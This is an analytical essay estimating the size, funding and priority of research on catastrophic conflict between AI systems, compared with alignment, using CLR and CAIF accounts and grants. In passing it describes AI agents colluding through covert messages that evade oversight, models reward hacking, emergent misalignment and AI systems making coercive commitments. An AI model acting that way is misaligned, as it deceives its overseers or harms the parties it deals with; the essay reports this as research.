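# How Neglected and How Tractable Is Research on Conflict Between AI Systems?

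## AI conflict research and the three-part estimate of a problem's priority

AI conflict research aims to prevent catastrophic conflict between advanced AI systems, or between people and governments who rely on them. These conflicts include wars that AI systems direct, threats that somebody carries out, and negotiations that collapse at great cost to everyone involved. The field is small. The related field of alignment, which works on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend, is much larger. Alignment is part of AI safety, which also includes tests for dangerous capabilities, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and, by some definitions, governance. People choosing careers or making grants want to know whether an extra researcher or dollar does more good in conflict research than in alignment. The usual way to estimate this is to split the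 question into importance, tractability and neglectedness.

### A war that nobody's AI got wrong

Suppose two countries dispute a territory, and each has handed the negotiation and much of its military planning to an AI system. Each system does what its government wants, which is to get as much of the territory as it can without unacceptable losses. Suppose also that the territory is worth 100 to each side, the first country has a 60% chance of winning a war, and a war would inflict losses of 30 on each side. Fighting is then worth 30 to the first country (60 minus 30) and 10 to the second (40 minus 30), so a peaceful split of 60 to 40 would leave each 30 better off than war. But the first system has irrevocably committed to attacking unless it gets 80, and the second to fighting rather than giving up more than 50, so they go to war. Each country would have done better by accepting the other's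 demand, which would have left the first with 50 and the second with 20.

The numbers and ultimatums are invented, but the dispute is adapted from *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London charity. In Clifton's version, the territory can't be divided, but the countries can still avoid the war if they both trust a simulator of it. They run the simulation once, and the simulated winner takes all the territory. Each side's expected share is the same as in a real war, and each avoids the losses of fighting.

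Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning AI agents with different actors does not prevent conflict if those actors' interests diverge. They expect well-aligned agents to reproduce human society's mix of cooperation and competition, possibly faster and on a larger scale. Clifton thinks the AI systems need not even be very agent-like, since people using narrow but powerful AI tools could fail to cooperate in the same ways.

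A decent objection is that capability plus alignment may be enough to prevent conflict. Separate work on conflict would then be redundant, and a donor would learn nothing from counting how few people do it. War is wasteful, and very capable systems should notice that. Hammond and colleagues grant that such systems could search through more possible settlements than human diplomats can, monitor compliance and act as mediators. But a system could bind itself to a disastrous bargaining position before it, or the people overseeing it, understood the position well, and becoming more capable later would not undo the commitment. Conflict work might also matter where alignment fails, if it is possible to make a misaligned system less prone to fight. Specialised work could therefore make a difference, but these arguments don't settle how often it would, which is where most of the disagreement lies.

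### Why rational parties fight

A war that leaves both sides worse off than some available settlement needs explaining. Clifton starts from a 1995 article by the political scientist James Fearon, which gives three explanations for war between rational agents: private information, the inability to commit to a settlement, and stakes that the parties cannot divide. The simulated war disposes of most of the third (Clifton takes this argument from Robert Powell, another scholar of bargaining). Researchers on AI conflict keep the first two and add two more:

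- Private information: each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and has reason to exaggerate them, so either may turn down an offer it should have taken.
- Inability to commit: a side that expects to lose ground may attack now, because its rival cannot credibly promise to honour today's terms once it is stronger.
- Commitments made too early: whoever first binds itself to a tough demand gains an advantage, so both may do it before finding out that their demands clash.
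- Spiteful preferences: an agent that values another's loss for its own sake may prefer fighting to every settlement on offer.

Early commitment is probably the least familiar of these. Clifton illustrates it with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, both get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, both get −10. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver can still steer, so each wants to do it first. Clifton uses the term "commitment race" for the same situation among AI systems, or their overseers, who commit themselves to threats.

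Crashes can happen in this game without any race. In one equilibrium, each driver chooses at random. With these payoffs, each drives on 10% of the time, so they crash in one game out of a hundred. That is a very high risk if the crash is a war between great powers. More openness between the drivers can reduce or increase the danger. A country that watches its rival closely may catch it building a doomsday device, but openness also gives each side more reason to commit itself, because throwing out your steering wheel has little point unless the other driver sees you do it.

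None of the four causes is unique to machines. Clifton expects AI to change how they operate, because AI systems may be able to make credible commitments, modify themselves or build successors, and model one another in ways that people cannot. Some of these changes would make conflict less likely. For example, two systems that could inspect each other's workings would have fewer secrets to fight over. But AI would also create new problems. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which applies the same bargaining theory to a war between AI and humans, predicts information failures because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. Both difficulties would presumably also make it harder for a government to assess a rival's AI.

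Spite differs from the other causes of conflict because it concerns what an agent wants, so honest disclosure and binding promises would not remove it. It might come from training. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* mentions unpublished work on whether an AI system that learns by playing constant-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, then behaves spitefully in other settings.

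### Conflict, miscoordination and collusion

Groups of AI agents can fail in ways that have little to do with war. Hammond and colleagues classify these failures by the agents' objectives and by whether anyone intended them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, two language models each control a car, and both have the goal of making way for an emergency vehicle. One was trained on American rules (pull right) and the other on Indian rules (pull left). They blocked the emergency vehicle's path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Hammond and colleagues expect such problems to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting each other.

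Conflict is failure among agents whose goals differ but overlap, so both sides could gain from a deal. The authors are less hopeful about general progress here, and say that more capable agents may produce worse outcomes.

Collusion is the opposite problem, in which agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete. The report's main example is the German petrol market, where stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017 and margins rose by 28% in local duopolies. Collusion also matters for alignment, because some schemes for supervising AI depend on one system reporting honestly on another. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion between language models in simulated markets, cites the taxonomy's warning that agents may coordinate through covert messages that naive oversight misses.

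This taxonomy defines conflict too broadly for estimating neglect. Hammond and colleagues count as conflict any outcome that falls short of the Pareto frontier in a setting of partly shared interests. An outcome is on the frontier if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. The definition covers the invented war, but also lawsuits, overfishing, and an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. AI conflict research here means research on the catastrophic end of that range. An estimate of neglect is meaningless if it measures the size of the problem by wars alone but the size of the field by everyone who works on any kind of conflict.

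### Where the field came from

Game theorists and international relations scholars have studied bargaining and war for decades. The attempt to build a separate research programme that applies their work to powerful AI is recent, and two documents from 2020 did much to shape it.

Clifton's agenda came out in January of that year. Its stated aim is to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation among transformative AI systems, meaning systems that change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton asks how AI systems could make credible promises, which bargaining strategies rational agents would prefer to war, and how to deflect threats. The work on deflecting threats later grew into the study of safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave no party worse off.

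The second document, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), is broader. It proposes a field of AI research that would help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Most of its authors worked at DeepMind. The paper organises the field around four capabilities: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions. Its opening illustrations are self-driving cars in traffic and preparation for pandemics. Conflict is one of several subjects in this field, and much cooperative AI research concerns agents whose interests don't conflict.

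Dafoe and colleagues also warn that some cooperative skills are closely related to coercive ones. The clearest example is the ability to make binding promises, which is also the ability to make binding threats. So research can count as cooperative AI without reducing conflict, and could conceivably make it worse.

In May 2021, a commentary in *Nature* announced the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), now a UK charity that funds research in the area. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, says that the *Open Problems* paper inspired the foundation's work. CAIF began with a $15 million commitment from a single funder, a Swiss nonprofit called the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The nonprofit later changed its name to Polaris Ventures and then, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Cooperative AI Foundation*, to Macroscopic Ventures. Anyone adding up grants could mistake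 the three names for separate donors and count the same money more than once. The taxonomy by Hammond and colleagues is CAIF's first technical report.

### The three factors

*ITN framework*, another entry in the same wiki, credits the method of estimating priorities to Holden Karnofsky, who developed it around 2013 for the charity evaluator GiveWell. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours made that form popular. An extra unit of resources can be a person working for a year or a dollar. The good it does is a product of three terms:

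$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra unit}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\%\text{ of problem solved}} \times \frac{\%\text{ of problem solved}}{\%\text{ more resources}} \times \frac{\%\text{ more resources}}{\text{extra unit}}$$

The first term is importance, the second is tractability and the third is neglectedness. "% of problem solved" and "% more resources" each appear once in a denominator and once in a numerator, so they cancel. This leaves good done per extra unit, which is the quantity the donor wanted.

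Some invented numbers show how it behaves. One field has 50 researchers and another has 1,000. A new person adds 2% to the first and 0.1% to the second. Say that in both fields 1% more resources solves 0.1% of the problem. The newcomer then solves 0.2% of the first problem or 0.01% of the second, a ratio of 20 that comes entirely from neglectedness. If the first problem is also 20 times harder to make progress on, or solving it would do a twentieth as much good, the advantage is gone. (The straight-line arithmetic is only safe for small additions, because returns probably diminish, roughly logarithmically.)

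80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores the factors on a logarithmic scale, where two points represent a tenfold difference, so one adds the scores instead of multiplying the factors. A field with 100 full-time staff gets 8 for neglectedness and one with 1,000 gets 6. 80,000 Hours warns that the method is easy to abuse, because a narrowly defined problem tends to look better than a broad one and a motivated person can raise or lower a score by changing the definition. The remedy is to use the same definition of the problem for all three factors.

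Work that helps by accident also complicates the estimate. 80,000 Hours normally counts only people who are deliberately working on a problem. It accounts for everyone else by lowering tractability, reasoning that they have probably already tried many of the promising approaches. Conflict research gets a lot of accidental help, including from economists who study bargaining and computer scientists who train agents to play games together. Alignment gets it too, because companies want products that do what customers ask. Leaving out the economists while counting the companies' product teams would make conflict research look more neglected, relative to alignment, than it is.

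*Against neglectedness*, an essay from 2017, argues that the formula's cancelling terms are trivial, since one could multiply and divide by the number of dragons in Westeros and get an equally valid equation. This is true, but the formula is still useful if the separate terms are easier to estimate than the whole, and neglectedness at least is something one can count. The essay also observes that the formula breaks down for a problem nobody works on, since any addition to zero is an infinite percentage increase. This doesn't affect conflict research, because some people already work on it. A third objection applies more strongly to this field. Some problems yield almost nothing until the last piece is in place, so diminishing returns hardly matter for them. Protection against threats could be like this if it works only once every major AI developer has adopted it, and in that case a small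 field has a long way to go before it does any good.

Applied to conflict research and alignment, the three factors draw on quite different kinds of evidence:

| Factor | Unit | What supplies the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | good done per % of the problem solved | the reader's own view of how bad AI conflict would be |
| Tractability | % solved per % more resources | theoretical results, experiments, and whether anyone adopts them |
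| Neglectedness | % more resources per extra person or dollar | counts of people and money in both fields |

The formula also assumes that the extra unit of resources isn't taken from other valuable work. If a grant draws a researcher out of alignment, alignment loses that person's work, and none of the three terms counts the loss. Let *s* be the displacement share, the fraction of the person's time or the donor's money that would otherwise have gone to alignment. The net gain is then the good done in conflict research minus *s* times the good the same unit would have done in alignment. The share is 1 for someone choosing between job offers in the two fields and close to 0 for a game theorist who would never have worked on alignment, which makes hiring the game theorist easier to justify.

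## Counting the people and money in AI conflict research

The size of the field depends mostly on which projects one includes. The central estimate below is that about 15 full-time-equivalent people work on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems. Several hundred people probably work on AI agents that learn to play games in which the players' interests partly conflict, and some of their results may also help with preventing catastrophic conflict. More careful counting can't resolve a difference that large, so anyone making or checking an estimate has to decide first which projects to include.

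### Three boundaries

The narrow boundary covers only AI conflict research, the work aimed at catastrophic conflict. The middle boundary covers that plus the rest of cooperative AI and multi-agent safety, so it also takes in miscoordination, collusion and smaller conflicts. The wide boundary adds all other research on learning agents in mixed-motive games, where the players' interests partly agree and partly clash. Much of that research is ordinary machine learning, and the people doing it may not think about safety at all. (A few projects inside the middle boundary concern agents with identical goals, so they involve no mixed-motive game. The wide totals below include them anyway.)

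The narrow boundary is the natural choice for someone whose estimate of importance is about wars and carried-out threats. It also fits 80,000 Hours' practice of counting only deliberate work. The wide count gives some idea of how many researchers might find a useful result by accident. The whole estimate has to use the same boundary.

A project's category depends on what its researchers want to achieve, not on who pays for it or which methods it uses. A project is narrow if its researchers want to prevent, predict or measure threats, coercion, failed bargaining or fighting that involves advanced AI systems and could do harm on a very large scale. Any other project is middle if its researchers want AI agents to interact more safely or cooperatively, with each other or with people. A project that is neither narrow nor middle is wide if it studies learning agents whose interests partly clash.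 Projects that meet none of these tests don't count. If a project has several aims, each count should include only a fraction of its people and money.

### Sorting CAIF's grants

The Cooperative AI Foundation had 12 grants on its public list in December 2024, and the Cooperative AI Foundation published details of five more in July 2025. Here is how the rule sorts seven of them:

| Project | Amount and years | Boundary | Reason |
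|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), Carnegie Mellon | $500,000, 2021–2025 | narrow, perhaps only in part | seeks ways to avoid catastrophic cooperation failure between AI systems |
| Other-regarding goals, CLR | £74,344, 2025–2026 | narrow | studies how training might make a model spiteful |
| Coercive capabilities, Uppsala | 639,830 SEK, 2025–2026 | narrow | measures how well AI systems can coerce, and the resulting risks |
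| Agent interaction and international security, SIPRI | 373,000 SEK, 2025 | narrow | assesses dangers to peace from AI agents that interact |
| Measuring cooperation, Michigan | $347,424, 2024–2026 | middle | develops tests of how cooperative AI agents are |
| Collective cooperative intelligence, Bonn | €172,000, 2023–2025 | wide | asks when learning agents start to cooperate without anyone designing them to |
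| Policy aggregation, Harvard | $233,264, 2024–2025 | doubtful | asks how one AI system should serve people who disagree |

(SIPRI is the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.)

Some of these placements are debatable. The aim of Vincent Conitzer's lab, FOCAL, puts it inside the narrow boundary, but the lab pursues that aim by laying foundations in decision theory and game theory. Those would be just as useful for agents that only need to split a bill, so one could reasonably discount the lab by half.

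The Harvard policy project is a more doubtful case. Ariel Procaccia is developing ways to combine a group's preferences into one policy for an AI system, either by voting or by maximising the product of everyone's utilities. The project doesn't involve AI agents interacting with each other or people bargaining with them, so it looks like alignment with a group rather than a single user. But CAIF funds it as cooperative AI, so someone who sorts by funder would put it in the middle category. Either choice is fine as long as the project isn't counted in both categories.

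Another Harvard grant, for $213,707, supports AI tools for people who negotiate in humanitarian crises. The conflicts are real, but the AI system is an assistant rather than a party or a weapon, so the project falls in the middle category under the rule.

At rough exchange rates, the 17 grants total about £2.9m. The four narrow ones make up 19% of that, or 5% without FOCAL, so most of the research CAIF funds is not AI conflict research in the narrow sense. The list is incomplete because CAIF had made at least four other grants in 2025 that it hadn't yet published, but they would need to be unusual to change that conclusion.

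### The Center on Long-Term Risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is probably the largest employer inside the narrow boundary. According to its *Annual report and financial statements* for 2024, it spent £2,355,759 that year and had an average of 17 staff, counting part-timers pro rata. Both figures overstate how much research was going on.

The Charity Commission's *Financial history* of CLR has its spending rising from £1.72m in 2022 to £2.01m in 2023 and £2.36m in 2024, which looks like healthy growth. The breakdown in the accounts suggests otherwise:

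| CLR's spending | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | £937,419 | £856,649 |
| Premises and depreciation | £731,542 | £998,983 |
| Grants to others | £34,004 | £137,486 |
| Everything else | £304,771 | £362,641 |
| Total | £2,007,736 | £2,355,759 |

CLR was leaving its office in 2024, so it wrote off the improvements it had made to the building and set aside £115,000 for repairs it might owe the landlord. Premises and depreciation cost more than staff. Excluding those costs and grants, spending hardly changed, from £1.24m in 2023 to £1.22m in 2024. At the end of 2024, CLR had £57,600 in lease payments due over the following year, compared with £417,047 a year earlier. Replacing the old premises costs with the new lease gives a normal year's spending of about £1.4m, which is a better figure to use than £2.36m.

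CLR's headcount is also odd. Its average staff rose from 13 to 17 between 2023 and 2024 while its staff costs fell, so the cost per head dropped from about £72,000 to £50,000. Summer fellows may explain part of this if CLR counted them as staff, but ten fellows working for two months come to fewer than two full-time equivalents (FTE, one person's full working time for a year). At the 2023 cost per head, the 2024 staff costs would have paid for 12 people. CLR probably had between 12 and 17 full-time staff in 2024, and some of them worked on operations and events.

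Most of CLR's work in 2024 could fairly be counted inside the narrow boundary, because AI conflict was its main research programme. Its researchers studied commitment races, traits that make AI systems prone to conflict, and safe Pareto improvements. CLR also had a smaller programme to find neglected ways to reduce s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale.

This changed in 2025, and the Center on Long-Term Risk now concentrates its experiments on undesirable personas in language models, meaning characters that a model can adopt. Its researchers contributed to the original paper on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave maliciously much more generally. They also led work on inoculation prompting, a simple technique for influencing what a model generalises from its training. Researchers at Anthropic found that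 the technique can prevent reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

Under the rule above, research on personas counts as alignment, with the exception of CLR's unpublished research on spite. The published results are about whether a single model behaves badly, regardless of whom it is dealing with, and the follow-up work that CLR mentions comes from OpenAI, Anthropic and others who want their models to behave. One can argue that this is conflict research, since CLR took up the subject because of s-risks and a malicious AI system would be a dangerous party to any negotiation.

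That leaves two other streams of research. One covers safe Pareto improvements, where CLR has begun to draft policies for AI companies to adopt. It also covers acausal trade, meaning deals between agents that cannot communicate but can predict one another, where mistakes need not involve conflict. The other stream, which CLR calls strategic readiness, studies when an intervention against s-risks is safe to carry out and when it might backfire. It serves both the bargaining work and the personas work. If the three streams are the same size and strategic readiness splits evenly between the other two, about half of CLR's work is on conflict. The even split is a guess, and anything from a third to 70% seems possible.

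CLR has also lost senior people. Jesse Clifton, whose agenda helped found the field, stepped down as executive director in January 2025. Mia Taylor, who became research director and is named on the CAIF grant for research on spite, left that August. For 2026, CLR wanted to raise $400,000 and hire one to three researchers for personas, one for strategic readiness, and a community coordinator. None of those posts is for research on safe Pareto improvements, so CLR could add all three to five people without doing much more work on bargaining.

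Later accounts would replace some of this guesswork. A trustee signed CLR's 2024 accounts only on 29 October 2025, so the 2025 accounts could easily appear as late in 2026.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) does some research itself, but it mainly pays other people to do it. Its *Trustees' report and financial statements* for 2024 give total spending of £1,731,887, including £1,028,238 on grants, £381,545 on staff and £249,931 on events. CAIF had an average of six employees that year, up from five in 2023 and three in 2022.

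CAIF's spending varies too much for a single year to be a good guide to its size. The Charity Commission's *Financial history* of CAIF lists spending of £92,000 in 2022, £2.35m in 2023 and £1.73m in 2024. The lower total in 2024 doesn't mean that CAIF was shrinking overall, because grants fell by almost £800,000 while the cost of its own activities nearly doubled, from £354,771 to £683,843. The three-year average of £1.39m is a reasonable figure for a typical year, since the very low spending in 2022 pulls it down but some of the money also pays for research that continues into 2026.

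The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) gets most of its income from one donor, Macroscopic Ventures, which has committed $11.4m over four years, including $3.0m for 2024. Counting the whole pledge as 2024 income would overstate Macroscopic's contribution for that year almost fourfold. *Chief Executive Officer*, a CAIF job advertisement from spring 2026, also mentions the $15m commitment from Macroscopic that launched the foundation. The $11.4m may be part of that $15m, so adding them could count the same money twice.

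The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) seems likely to grow. At the end of 2024, it planned to hire two research analysts and a communications officer. Fernández Ashman (2026) reports in *CAIF Appoints First CEO* that Brigit Goebelbecker will become CEO in October 2026, after two years at the UK's AI Security Institute, which grew from dozens of staff to hundreds in that time. Gillian Hadfield, who chairs CAIF's trustees, wants the foundation to "accelerate and scale its efforts". CAIF has already filed its 2025 accounts at Companies House, and they would be the first source to check when updating the figures here.

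### Universities, laboratories and security institutes

University groups are harder to count than charities, because a grant pays for only part of a lab and a lab works on many things. CAIF's $500,000 for FOCAL is about $100,000 per calendar year from 2021 to 2025. That might support one junior researcher, or two if they are students. Conitzer presumably has other funding and other people, so the central estimate below uses a guess of three FTE for FOCAL.

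Jakob Foerster's group at Oxford, the Foerster Lab for AI Research (FLAIR), received £166,370 from CAIF for 2021 to 2023. The grant paid for the lab's first postdoctoral researcher, Christian Schroeder de Witt. FLAIR studies machine learning among several agents, including agents that try to influence how the others learn. Some of this work is cooperative AI, which falls within the middle boundary, and the rest falls only within the wide one. CAIF helped set up the lab, but that is not a reason to count all of its work as narrow.

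There is even less evidence about AI companies. Google DeepMind clearly has people working on interactions between agents, since it maintains Concordia, a software library for simulating groups of language-model agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Blog* announced a second version in August 2025, but the release doesn't show how many people work on the library or whether any of them thinks about war. The estimates below allow 15 FTE for multi-agent safety at all the companies together, with a range from 5 to 50, and this is the least supported component of the middle count.

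Security studies may be the largest omission from the narrow count. Researchers on AI conflict mostly come from a small community concerned with AI safety and s-risks, and they tend to count one another. But a scholar of nuclear strategy who wants to stop military AI systems from escalating a crisis would also qualify for the narrow count. The SIPRI grant is an example from outside that community, intended to bring the subject to the attention of diplomats who deal with international security. There could be a dozen more people like this, or a great many more if one counts research on today's military AI, and the high estimate allows for some of them.

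### The $10 million call

A recent announcement could make all these figures out of date. In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) invited researchers worldwide to apply for a share of up to $10m. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic funder, and ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British government funder of ambitious research. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, is also supporting the call.

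Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 in one tier or $1m in the other. At the maximum amounts, the money would fund about 33 awards if all were in the smaller tier, or 10 if all were in the larger. Applications closed on 9 August, with awards due in the autumn. CAIF had announced none on its blog as of October 2026.

The number of awards that will concern conflict is therefore unknown, but the call's four priority areas give some indication. They are test environments for groups of agents, the science of agent networks, infrastructure for agents' identity, reputation and commitments, and the oversight and control of agents after deployment. None of them is explicitly about conflict. The work on commitments comes closest, though it could help agents make threats as well as promises. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, argues that making individual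 models safe and aligned is not enough once agents belonging to different people start to interact. This is an argument for multi-agent safety in general, which puts the call inside the middle boundary.

The sums are still large for such a small field. CAIF's accounts record the $3.0m it received for 2024 as about £2.36m, which implies a rate of $1.27 to the pound. At that rate, $10m is £7.9m. If all of it were paid out over two years, it would add £3.9m a year, more than double what CAIF spent in 2024. If a fifth of the money went to narrow projects, which is about the share in the most generous reading of CAIF's past grants, the narrow field would gain around £800,000 a year, an increase of more than half on the central estimate below. If none of it did, the narrow field would be as neglected as before.

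The call is also easy to count more than once. Google DeepMind announced it on the same day in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), and Technion, an Israeli university, listed it under one funder's name in *Schmidt Sciences*, a notice for its researchers. Someone who tallied announcements by funder could count the $10m as $30m.

### Double counts and part-timers

The same thing happens with smaller grants. CAIF's £74,344 for research on spite is recorded as a grant in CAIF's accounts and as spending in those of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). According to CLR's *Transparency* page, CLR also receives money from Macroscopic Ventures, which is CAIF's main donor. Adding up what Macroscopic gives, what CAIF grants and what CLR spends could therefore count the same money three times. The solution is to count money only where it pays for somebody's work, which means including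 all of CLR's spending on conflict research and excluding its grant from CAIF. Universities mix money from many sources, so the size of the grant has to be used for them instead.

People can also be counted twice. When Clifton stepped down, CLR gave him an advisory role that included some research, and he became a trustee of CAIF in June 2025. A list drawn from both charities would include him under each, though a trustee may spend only a few days a year on the role.

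Multi-year grants cause a different error, because CAIF charges an unconditional grant to its accounts in the year it makes the offer, even if the research will take three years. In 2024, it recorded £276,001 for the University of Michigan, roughly the whole of the $347,424 it awarded for measuring cooperation from 2024 to 2026. A single year's share is closer to £92,000. But an estimate that left out every grant from before 2024 would miss people whose work those grants were still funding.

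Counting every person named on a grant as a full-time researcher inflates the headcount most. CAIF's 17 grants name 21 people, most of them academics who also teach, supervise students and run other projects. Judging by what CLR and CAIF spend per employee, a researcher costs about £70,000 a year, so the grants' £2.9m would pay for about 41 years of work. The grants run from 2021 to 2027, so they support about six people at a time, and fewer after universities take their overheads. Some of those six will be students the grants don't name.

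Spending on doctoral students is easy to undercount. Of the 16 fellows the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) chose in its first round, eight received full funding and eight received other benefits. For 2027, its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing, plus small equipment grants, but no tuition or living stipend. A fellow might therefore work full time on cooperative AI while CAIF pays for very little of it. The headcount should include that fellow, and the spending total should include the stipend, whoever pays it.

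### Adding it up

The narrow headcount has four parts. For CLR, the central estimate is half of 12 staff. The low estimate is a third of a smaller team of about eight, to allow for the departures, and the high estimate is 70% of 17. The other entries are guesses that start from the grants above.

| Narrow boundary, FTE | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLR | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| FOCAL | 1 | 3 | 6 |
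| CAIF staff and other CAIF grants | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Independent researchers, AI companies, security institutes | 1 | 4 | 18 |
| Total | 5 | 15 | 40 |

The central estimate for money is £1.3m a year. This is the sum of half of CLR's £1.4m, about a tenth of CAIF's £1.39m, and £70,000 for each of six people whom neither charity pays. The high estimate uses CLR's full spending for 2024, including the cost of leaving the office, so it is generous.

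Most of the additional people inside the middle boundary are at universities. The central estimate adds 8 people at CAIF, 20 on its grants and fellowships, 20 in other university groups and nonprofits, and 15 at AI companies. Including the 15 people inside the narrow boundary, the total is about 80. The estimate assumes that each company researcher costs £250,000, which makes them almost half of the middle field's spending. If they cost twice as much, the central total would rise from £8m to £12m. These figures exclude the $10m call because nobody has yet announced who will receive the money.

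The wide count is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. CAIF has run two contests on cooperation between agents at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They attracted 117 teams in 2023 and 197 participants in 2024. Many entrants were presumably students who spent only a few weeks on the contest, so the 197 participants amount to fewer than 197 FTE. But most people who study mixed-motive games will never have entered either contest. A range from 150 to 1,500 FTE allows for both the part-time entrants and the researchers who didn't enter.

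Researchers working on s-risks and researchers working on AI conflict are overlapping but different groups, though people sometimes use the size of the first as a stand-in for the size of the second. For example, CLR's research on personas is about s-risks and mostly not about conflict, while SIPRI's study is about conflict and has no evident connection with s-risks. A published figure for s-risk staffing could therefore be close to the narrow total even if it includes different people.

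The central headcount is 33 times as large under the wide boundary as under the narrow one. Within the narrow boundary, the high estimate is 8 times the low one. In the table, "I" marks figures that are mainly inferred, and "P" marks figures based partly on published accounts and partly on inference. No total comes entirely from published figures.

| Boundary | FTE: low | FTE: central | FTE: high | Annual spending: low | Annual spending: central | Annual spending: high |
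|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 5 (P) | 15 (P) | 40 (I) | £0.6m (P) | £1.3m (P) | £3.6m (P) |
| Middle, including narrow | 35 (I) | 80 (I) | 200 (I) | £4m (P) | £8m (I) | £23m (I) |
| Wide, including middle | 150 (I) | 500 (I) | 1,500 (I) | £12m (I) | £38m (I) | £114m (I) |

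## Counting the people and money in alignment

Alignment research is far larger than AI conflict research, but how much larger depends on what each field is taken to include. When both are defined equally broadly, alignment has roughly 15 to 40 times as many people. Comparing narrowly defined conflict research with all of AI safety raises the ratio to about 120. The ratios for money are higher, but they are less certain because AI companies don't publish what they spend on safety.

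### An equally strict boundary

Alignment proper covers only people who work on alignment itself. Technical AI safety includes alignment plus tests for dangerous capabilities, interpretability, security, and AI control, which is meant to limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned. AI safety as a whole also includes policy, governance and advocacy.

The narrow count of conflict research excludes most of what the Cooperative AI Foundation funds. An equally strict count of alignment research must also exclude people who test models for hacking skills or lobby for legislation. Narrow conflict research should therefore be compared with alignment proper. For the middle boundary, the closest match is technical AI safety.

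The wide boundary has no comparable count in alignment. It includes game researchers, whose counterparts in alignment are the engineers who train commercial chatbots to follow instructions, and nobody seems to have counted those engineers.

Nguyen and Barnett (2026), in *PSA: Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment*, draw a much narrower boundary, counting only work that directly tries to align AI systems far more capable than people. Their list starts with the Alignment Research Center, where McAleese's count (below) has four people, and includes only parts of Google DeepMind. They aren't very confident about where the boundary should go, and one reader of *PSA* replied that aligning weaker systems also matters for AI risk. Anyone who prefers this boundary should also apply it to research on conflict, where it would exclude work on current models, such as the Uppsala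 project on coercion, and might leave fewer than ten people.

### McAleese's headcount

The most detailed public count is McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). McAleese searched for organisations, partly with an AI research tool, and visited their websites. He estimated the number of staff at each from its team page, LinkedIn and its published work. He describes the final figures as intuitive guesses.

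His technical list comes to 629 full-time equivalents (FTE), or 604 without three groups that closed in 2024. His non-technical list, which covers governance, policy and advocacy, comes to 500. These figures are usually rounded to 600 technical and 500 non-technical, or 1,100 in all. An earlier version had 620 active technical staff, partly because it listed Apart Research twice. The total already includes a little conflict research, including five people at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and eight in Vincent Conitzer's group.

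In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), McAleese estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff. Technical staff seem to have doubled in three years and non-technical staff to have grown fivefold, but some of that growth comes from counting differently. The 2022 post estimated five people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, while the 2025 list has 25. A researcher at the centre commented that perhaps a quarter of its work is relevant to the risks from very powerful AI, which would reduce the 25 to about six.

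McAleese also estimates that the number of technical staff grew by 21% a year. He assumes that each organisation has had its present number of staff since the year it was founded, so his model counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. This overstates the size of the early field and understates its growth rate.

### Missing people

The more serious objections are about people the list leaves out. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI pointed out that the method counts only staff at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. It misses academics who work on safety full time without using the label, as well as many Chinese groups. McAleese agreed that he was using staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the whole field.

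Where a second figure for an organisation exists, it is usually higher than McAleese's. The same researcher put the Center for Human-Compatible AI's technical staff at about 18, compared with 10 on the list. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with 30. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has recruited over 100 technical staff, according to the website of its grant programme, *The Alignment Project*, compared with 50 on the list, though some may have joined after the list was compiled. CLR's accounts point to at least 12 staff in 2024, more than twice McAleese's figure. These few cases aren't a random sample, but they suggest that the list's figures are substantially too low.

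A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* reached a similar conclusion. The post estimates that more than 100 technical researchers worked in the field in 2016, while the earlier version estimated fewer than 50. The commenter argued that if McAleese keeps discovering people who were already working on safety years earlier, the true total today may be 50% to 100% above his estimate. This argument is weaker than it looks because the two versions model staffing differently. The old one assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily, so switching to constant staffing would have raised the 2016 figures even if McAleese had found nobody new.

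### Safety staff inside AI companies

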